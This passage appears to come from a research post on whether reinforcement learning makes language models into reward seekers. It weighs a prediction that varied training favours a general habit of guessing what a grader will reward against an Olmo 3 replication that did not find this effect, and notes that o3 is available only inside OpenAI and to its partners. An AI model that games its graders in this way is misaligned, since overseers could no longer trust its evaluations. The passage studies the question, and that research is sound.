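Van der Weij and colleagues predict that, for the same amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, led to the same hypothesis. If it is right, developers who train a policy on more kinds of task and check reduce what it gains from exploiting any one of them, but increase what it gains from a general habit of guessing what the grader will reward.

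However, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) repeated the belief experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. One model can't settle the matter, and o3's training run may have been longer or more varied. But researchers can repeat the Olmo test, whereas the o3 versions are available only inside OpenAI and to its partners.
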